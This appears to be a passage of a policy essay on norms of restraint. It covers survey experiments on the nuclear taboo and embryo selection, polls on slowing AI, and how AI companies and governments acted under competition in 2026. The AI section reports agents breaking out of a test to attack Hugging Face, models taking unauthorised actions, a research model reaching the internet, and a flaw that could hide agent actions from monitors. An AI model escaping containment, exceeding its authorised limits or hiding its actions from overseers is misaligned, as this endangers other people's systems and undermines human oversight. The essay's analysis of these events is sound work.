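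| Conventional attack's chance of success | Nuclear attack's chance of success | Preferred the nuclear attack | Would approve of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 20% | 48% |
| 70% | 90% | 51% | 56% |
| 45% | 90% | 69% | 77% |

When both weapons were equally effective, only 20% of people preferred the nuclear one, which shows some aversion to nuclear weapons. When the nuclear weapon had a 20-point advantage in effectiveness, 51% preferred it. Daryl Press told Pacific Standard that he and his colleagues had expected strong resistance, but found that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale". The groups were small enough that each figure could easily be 8 points too high or too low, so the study doesn't prove that a majority would prefer the nuclear weapon for a small advantage. But the increase is far too large to be chance.

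Nearly a third of the participants still preferred the conventional attack when it was only half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one. Press and colleagues found that opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. That fear is a good reason to preserve a norm, but someone who weighs it against the chance of success is treating nuclear attack as an option rather than a taboo.

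The last column is the best guide to the penalty a president might face at home. Even when a nuclear attack offered no military advantage, almost half said they would approve of it afterwards. In another version, the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. Only 39% preferred it, but 52% would have approved afterwards. Bedell Smith may have been right about the American public when he predicted in 1953 that a quick success would earn forgiveness.

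In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) surveyed Americans about a hypothetical modern war in which the president faces a choice like Truman's. The July 2015 sample included 620 Americans, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can order a march on Tehran, in which 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

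*Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, published in The National Interest, reports that 67% of respondents preferred a conventional bombing that killed 100,000 civilians to an invasion. Support fell to 56% when a nuclear weapon killed the same number, and to 48% when it killed 2 million. About 59% said they would approve if the president ordered either nuclear attack. The 11-point gap between the two attacks with equal death tolls measures the effect of the weapon itself, and it is small compared with the share who would accept the deliberate killing of civilians by either means.

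Respondents had motives besides saving soldiers. In a version that offered a diplomatic settlement that kept Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader, more than 40% were still willing to kill 100,000 Iranians, which War on the Rocks interpreted as a hunger for vengeance. Most supporters of a nuclear attack also said that ordinary Iranians were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. People may not apply the norm against killing civilians to victims they see as guilty.

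### A newer version of the Iran experiment

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Paul Slovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans in September and October 2024. They varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. When the scenario mentioned no American deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. The share was above 20% with 100 expected American deaths and reached 50% with 40,000. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose less, from 14.8% to 35.9%.

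Support again depended on how much would be lost through restraint. Respondents also showed more restraint than in 2015, when 56% chose the smaller nuclear strike to save 20,000 soldiers. But this is not good evidence that the taboo has grown stronger, because the newer study recruited participants differently, through an online platform that supplied equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

People's choices also depended on which options they had seen earlier. One group first chose between the ground war and the bomb that would kill 100,000, and the other between the ground war and a bomb that would kill 2 million. Both groups then chose among all three options, and 32% of the first group chose one of the bombs, compared with 40% of the second. One participant in the second group said killing 100,000 instead of 2 million was "kind of like a bargain". An adviser who wanted a president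 to use a nuclear weapon might therefore start by proposing a deadlier strike.

Attitudes to punishment mattered even more. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight views each person held, such as support for the death penalty and belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. In a country where one person can order a launch, that person's character may matter more than the average strength of the norm.

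### Officials and the public

The nuclear taboo may be stronger among the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons than among the public. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, note that several studies have found large differences between officials and the public, and that officials in war games are often reluctant to recommend nuclear attack. They then tested whether public opinion influences officials. Their participants were 103 members of the British parliament and 826 British and American government employees who worked on policy.

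Each participant imagined advising their president or prime minister after an Iranian chemical weapons attack killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops. The briefing included an invented poll in which 81% of the public supported a nuclear response or, in another version, 81% opposed it. The table shows how many participants said they were likely to recommend a nuclear response.

| Participants | Told that the public was opposed | Told that the public was in favour |
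|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The difference among parliamentarians narrowly missed conventional statistical significance, but it was about as large as the one among British government employees. Public attitudes could therefore affect nuclear decisions even if officials privately feel a stronger taboo. Public opinion made less difference in another scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, so a norm may lose some of its influence once someone else has broken it.

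The results are not strong evidence of a taboo among officials, since a third of the Americans were likely to recommend a nuclear attack that most of the public opposed. However, the scenario made restraint unusually difficult. The leader had already publicly threatened a nuclear response, so choosing conventional weapons would have meant going back on that threat.

Other critics question the wording of the surveys. Smetana and colleagues describe an experiment by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery in which support for bombing an Iranian city fell after respondents read a reminder of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reduced support by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes. Their experiment instead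 used statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

A survey scenario that reminds respondents of the rules is no more neutral than one that omits them, because the reminder may suggest which answer the researchers want. In a real crisis, people would hear arguments from both sides. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Sagan and Valentino have also found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in the press. The public's commitment to the norm may therefore depend on who speaks first and how persuasively, which would make it hard to measure in advance.

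For other countries to enforce the taboo, their citizens must also disapprove when a foreign government breaks it. In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, even by foreign countries. Support was no lower when an ally or partner launched the attack than when the respondent's own government did. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. A government that used the bomb against a non-nuclear enemy might thus escape condemnation from much of the public in friendly countries.

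### Embryos and the fear of being left behind

Ordinary people decide for themselves whether to use embryo selection or editing, and the competition is with other people's children. In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues surveyed 6,823 Americans for *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023). Each person answered questions about one of three services: editing embryos, screening embryos by polygenic score, or a course for the SAT, a university entrance test. The survey asked separately whether people morally objected to the service and whether they would use it.

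Respondents estimated how likely they would be to use the service to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. The researchers told them to assume that it was free. Those asked about a genetic service also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF. The researchers randomly told some respondents that one in ten people in their position used the service and others that nine in ten did.

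| Service | Had no moral objection | Average likelihood of using it | More than 50% likely to use it | Rise in average likelihood if nine in ten use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo editing | 41% | 34% | 28% | 4 points |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% | 4 points |

The random assignment helps to separate moral objection from fear of being left behind. Someone who thinks it wrong to edit an embryo has the same reason to refuse however many other parents do it, while someone who fears that their child will be left behind has a much stronger reason to edit when nine in ten parents are doing it, because universities have a limited number of places.

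An 80-point increase in other people's use raised willingness by only 4 or 5 points. If parents responded this weakly in practice, a cascade would be unlikely, because each new group of users would persuade a far smaller group to follow. But parents might respond more strongly to a neighbour's successful child than to a sentence in a survey.

Even this small effect may have a cause other than fear of being left behind. People may assume that a popular service works well, or that using it will not damage their reputation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the experiment with a benefit that doesn't depend on outdoing anyone, such as a lower risk of heart disease. If hearing that most parents use the service had the same effect in that experiment, competition for university places could not be the main cause.

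Willingness to use a technology can also differ between groups with similar moral views. Respondents under 35 had nearly the same moral views as the full sample, but their average likelihood of using embryo editing was 41%, compared with 34% overall. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because younger people are the natural users of reproductive technology. Polls limited to moral questions would miss this difference.

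Moral opinion can change quickly. In 1969 most Americans in a Harris poll objected to IVF, and the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on research. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% supported IVF. By 2022 only 6% of respondents in the survey by Meyer and colleagues called it morally wrong. The birth probably reassured people who had worried about safety, so some of the earlier opposition may not have been moral. Opposition to embryo editing could weaken in the same way if a clinic used it to produce healthy children.

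More recent surveys suggest that people still distinguish between preventing disease and choosing other traits. Dutchen (2024) reports in *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* that nearly three quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for disease risk, but only about a third approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues found a similar preference among 1,467 Americans in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*. They caution that people's willingness to test embryos may not predict which embryo they would implant after seeing the results.

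### Polls on slowing AI

Most Americans say they want AI companies to be more cautious. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that policy, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

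These questions measure different things. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban. Someone who wants proof of safety first may expect companies to provide it within months. Roussel and colleagues also report that about 60% supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, while 43% in a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. If the two figures describe similar groups, at least one American in six supported a pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction, perhaps because they worried about jobs or misinformation.

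More importantly, none of these questions mentions a downside to restraint. They resemble the first version of the terrorist scenario, in which restraint had no downside. Support for slowing AI might also fall sharply if respondents had to accept one, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead.

In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological rivalry, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. This suggests that people will accept some delay, but keeping safety rules is a much smaller sacrifice than a moratorium, and respondents were not told that a rival would overtake the United States.

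A survey experiment could measure how rivalry affects support for an AI pause. Researchers would ask everyone whether American companies should stop building more powerful AI for two years. They would tell a random third that Chinese companies would stop too, another third that Chinese companies would continue, and the rest nothing about China. The difference between the first two groups would show how far support depends on a rival's restraint. The last group's answers would show which of the two situations people imagine when a poll doesn't mention China, as most general questions about a pause don't.

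### Whether disapproval of AI carries a penalty

A poll can show that people dislike a technology without showing that anyone who builds or uses it loses standing. In 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported four experiments that give some evidence of stigma against people who use AI at work. Participants expected colleagues to think less of them for using it, and observers did rate workers who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help. Managers who seldom used AI themselves were also less willing to hire people who did.

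This stigma has little to do with the danger of AI. The observers were judging whether a colleague worked hard, so they might think equally badly of someone who copied from a friend. The stigma may also disappear as more managers use AI. A norm that restrained frontier development would have to penalise the companies and engineers that build the models, and it could do so even if everyone used the existing ones.

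Engineers probably care more about their colleagues' and future employers' opinions than the general public's. Some have resigned or signed open letters, so people inside the industry disapprove too. But a resignation mainly hurts the person who leaves, unless enough others follow or refuse to take the vacant job. 80,000 Hours argues that companies that hold back lose customers, investors and the best researchers to their rivals. If so, companies lose more in the market by showing restraint than by being reckless.

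By late 2026, widespread disapproval of rapid AI development had not become a norm with effective sanctions. The polls suggest that many people would like AI companies to slow down. But a norm also depends on people believing that others comply, and engineers can see that the leading companies are still building more powerful models. To find out whether a norm was forming, researchers would need to ask AI engineers whether they would refuse to work with someone who had joined a condemned project, and whether they believed their colleagues would refuse.

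Disapproval can influence governments without stigmatising anyone. The officials in the experiment by Smetana and colleagues changed their advice after reading a single poll result, although the people polled could not punish them. Politicians might respond similarly to polls on AI, particularly if voters cared enough about it to change their vote.

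## How AI companies have behaved under competition

A company's record can show what it will do when caution costs it money, which a survey cannot. AI companies have published rules about when they would hold back, and in 2026 two of them stopped work while their rivals continued.

### Rules with a clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

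The clause makes the replacement excuse company policy, because OpenAI's caution prevents less harm once someone else has released a dangerous system. Like the threat of retaliation in the repeated game, it might also discourage rivals from cutting corners, since they know OpenAI could follow. But a small developer trying to catch up may not care how OpenAI responds, and its careless release could still lead OpenAI to loosen its rules.

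In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to develop AI for "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people. It deleted the promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. Commercial rivalry may also have mattered, because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with American defence contractors a few months earlier.

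Anthropic had made the most demanding promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to act alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

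All these companies pointed to rivals, which supports the weak competition claim, though a company that just wants the revenue could also use rivals as an excuse. But the companies rewrote their rules openly instead of breaking them in secret, much as Finland and its neighbours followed the legal procedure for leaving the landmine treaty. The companies probably expected an open breach to hurt them.

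### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Many broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. These incidents did little lasting damage, but they showed that neither company could reliably contain its models.

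The table lists what the two companies stopped that year. It includes Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos models | About four months | Safeguards against hacking were not ready | Meta released Muse Spark in April |
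| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Anthropic also paused some training |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Some training of unreleased models, in riskier environments | Several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorised actions | OpenAI paused, then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
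| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Google released four Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

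### Accidents, lawsuits and reputation

The companies announced the August pauses soon after an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, including Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI. But he added that next time companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

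That remark points to a simpler explanation. A company whose software has broken into someone else's computers needs to find the fault before it causes another break-in, whatever its staff think. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. In the earlier algebra, the accident raised *C*, the ordinary cost of proceeding, so OpenAI had reason to stop even if *S*, the cost of breaking a norm, was zero. The letter may have made the pauses longer or encouraged the companies to publicise them, but the companies would probably have stopped some training without it.

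OpenAI's September pause fits this explanation even better. It began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for other ways out, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI decided for itself when to resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. If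 OpenAI had paused mainly to protect its reputation among safety researchers, it would have had good reason to have the evaluators confirm the fixes before it resumed.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also served OpenAI's interests. Few businesses want to buy an agent that enters systems without permission, and OpenAI was already facing inquiries in Washington. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Disapproval may have influenced how reliable OpenAI thought the new model had to be, but even a company with no critics would have had doubts about releasing it.

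Anthropic withheld Mythos before the summer's accidents, so the accidents cannot explain that decision. A shortage of computing power might explain it, since R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that Anthropic lacked the chips to offer such a model widely. The company had just stopped subscribers from using Claude through certain outside tools, and its website had been down for about 27 hours over 90 days (98.73% availability). But if Anthropic had only been short of chips, it could have sold Mythos to the highest bidders. It instead gave the model to selected partners working on cyber defence, along with $100 million in credits. Concern about hackers therefore seems to have been part of the reason, although the credits may also have helped Anthropic win valuable customers.

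Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced on 30 November, is the best candidate for restraint that wasn't prompted by an accident. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

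Part of this work would have been worthwhile even if nobody disapproved of haste. Anthropic was making its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. A competitor that stole them would get the benefit of Anthropic's investment almost free. Anthropic also had legal reasons for care. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus, the document it published for investors before listing its shares, warned that people could sue it over harm its models caused.

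Sceptics noticed that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Anthropic had therefore made the decision weeks before the shares dipped, although it could still have timed the announcement to please investors. The post also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's announcement.

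Reputation probably mattered more to this delay than to the pauses after accidents. In September Amodei had publicly asked the whole industry to slow down, and he would have looked insincere if Anthropic had not slowed down too. But he chose to make that request, so the delay is weaker evidence of a norm than it would be if colleagues had forced a reluctant company to stop.

### An attempt to build a norm

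In August 2025 Amodei called a pause impossible. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

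He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn more from newer models, so extra time would be useful. He was not proposing to halt training, and he wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China.

The essay proposes that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and a limit on the speed of AI development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. A joint speed limit is harder, partly because competitors that agree to delay their products can look like an illegal cartel. Amodei thought some forms of coordination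 would need government support.

The staff letter let engineers at four rival companies see that many of their competitors' employees also wanted a way to slow down. This helped lay the groundwork for a norm, which depends on what people expect of one another. But signers did not commit to refusing work, and a company that kept racing faced no penalty. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, so employees risked little by signing.

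Resigning is a greater sacrifice. In the week before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, echoed him, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The resignation helped bring the debate to the public, but it probably did not cause the essay, because Anthropic had already promised on 31 August to say more about pacing in the coming weeks.

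Within a day of the essay, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with it, which required very little of them. xAI's Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any policy. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI did more by promising to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic.

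The use of evaluators is the clearest case of a practice spreading from one AI company to another without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei describes one way a practice can spread. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. In this case, competition for staff strengthens a norm instead of eroding it. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates might exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

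Zvi also writes that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with inspections in arms control. Evaluators can only check whether a company has kept a promise to go slower, so their spread does not show that companies will accept the more demanding parts of the norm.

### Two yardsticks for slowing down

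A norm needs a rule clear enough for people to recognise a breach. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate what such waits would achieve. He works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research and negotiating an international slowdown.

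| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The estimates also assume that companies wait after each improvement, but Anthropic has promised the 14 days only as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks two weeks is absurdly short, and Amodei calls it a small first step.

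Hours after the second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement, "People must remain in control of the future". They wanted a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and society would raise that limit as safety improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people could monitor what the model was doing. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

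They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so a lower number is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. Outsiders could then see roughly how fast it was progressing, which would make a broken promise easier to detect. But Pachocki admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

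The two companies agreed that AI needed limits but proposed different ones. Amodei wants Congress to enforce his limits. According to UA.News, OpenAI's statement does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until the two companies agree on a rule, a company can claim to be pacing itself by whichever measure suits it.

Both companies also described the problem in terms close to the weak competition claim. OpenAI wrote that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. It wanted shared standards so that progress would not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). Martin, who studies national security at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

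### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think AI companies talk about danger to gain an advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company might welcome expensive tests and audits, for example, because a start-up could not afford them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's second essay. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

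Other critics fear that Anthropic wants regulation that is too weak. In October 2026, a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked. Policy researchers, including Nathan Calvin of the AI safety campaign group Encode AI, objected that the bill would override stricter state laws and make it hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous system, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a report in Chinese. Calvin then listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, including placing huge orders for computing power and changing its safety commitments, and argued that Anthropic's employees would have called them proof of greed if OpenAI had done them.

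Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. They included withholding Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law and imposing biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's criticisms better.

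The argument may have had some effect. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, and Amodei's second essay says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. It adds that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. If criticism caused this change, reputation can influence what a company lobbies for. But Amodei had already opposed overriding state laws in 2025, so he may only have been restating his own view after his staff departed from it.

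Albergotti (2025) defended Anthropic in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that its leaders sincerely believe what they say about AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually happens over years and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many of them distrust the industry.

An honest person can still propose rules that favour their own company, so it is more useful to ask whom the rules would burden than whether the person is sincere. Tests and audits would burden small companies most if the law applied to them. A waiting period for models much more capable than earlier ones would burden the leading company most and give followers time to catch up, so it would be an odd choice for a leader that only wanted to protect its position. It would suit a company that had fallen behind, and Zvi, in *Anthropic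 Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, so it does not seem to have been relying on a slowdown to catch up.

### Whether any company has given up a lead

A company that is ahead gives up its lead if its restraint lets a rival catch up. Anthropic's strongest claim to have done this concerns Mythos. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Even four months is a long lead in this industry. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail private ones by only about four months.

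A company that withholds a model is more certain to lose sales than to lose its technical lead. It can still use the model in its own research, and rivals can't copy the model by training their own on its answers, which is a common shortcut. Amodei's statement is therefore credible about revenue, but it does not establish that any competitor caught up because Anthropic waited.

Amodei called the six-week delay of pretraining "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. In Lifland's model, however, the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both men could be right. The delay could cost Anthropic sales, because customers cannot buy a model until it is finished. But it may do little to slow dangerous capabilities, which depend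 more on research, and Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

Anthropic could lose a large share of its sales by delaying new models, because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that did not adopt them. Anthropic was still releasing models shortly before its shares began trading, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but by 30 November it had paused further general releases of frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

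It is also hard to check how long Anthropic delayed. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble.

In a review published a few weeks before the second essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. According to Zvi's reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had to pursue recursive self-improvement or lose to its rivals, and that most of its pacing plan would work only if the whole industry took part.

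OpenAI's losses are harder to judge. It said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But OpenAI gave no figure, and an 11-day pause is short even for this industry. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could hurt OpenAI's competitive position more. Google has since claimed first place for Gemini 4 Neon on an index of coding ability, though that does not show that GPT-6.1 would have beaten it.

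By early December 2026, Anthropic had probably given up part of a lead once, by its own account, and no company had clearly given up first place for safety. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while a rival was visibly pulling ahead would be much stronger evidence of restraint under competition than the first six weeks of delay.

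## How governments weigh rivalry against restraint

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for shared limits on AI. No company can impose limits on its competitors, so both needed governments to help. American officials have mostly answered that limits would let China take the lead.

### The argument from China

Three days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's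 name for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The introduction to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which David Sacks co-signed, describes a race for global dominance and predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, is less absolute. In a recording played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he described China as "trailing substantially" and said the United States wanted to keep its lead. But according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), he also holds AI companies responsible for what their systems do, and said after the attack on Hugging Face that they could slow down at any time.

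The officials assume that China would keep going while the United States slowed down, that it would then overtake, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents a slowdown might prevent. Amodei shares much of this reasoning but thinks a lead leaves some room to slow down. In a passage quoted by Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. His position differs greatly from Johnson's, because a country that is seven months ahead can wait three months and still be in front, even if China never slows down.

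### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have reached the same level seven months later on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* puts the gap at around six months.

Other figures make the race look closer. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. This is compatible with a seven-month lag, because scores rise slowly once models answer most of a test's questions correctly. Gaining a few percentage points may then take many months. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* adds that high scores are weak evidence of how a model handles new problems, because models have seen many similar ones in training.

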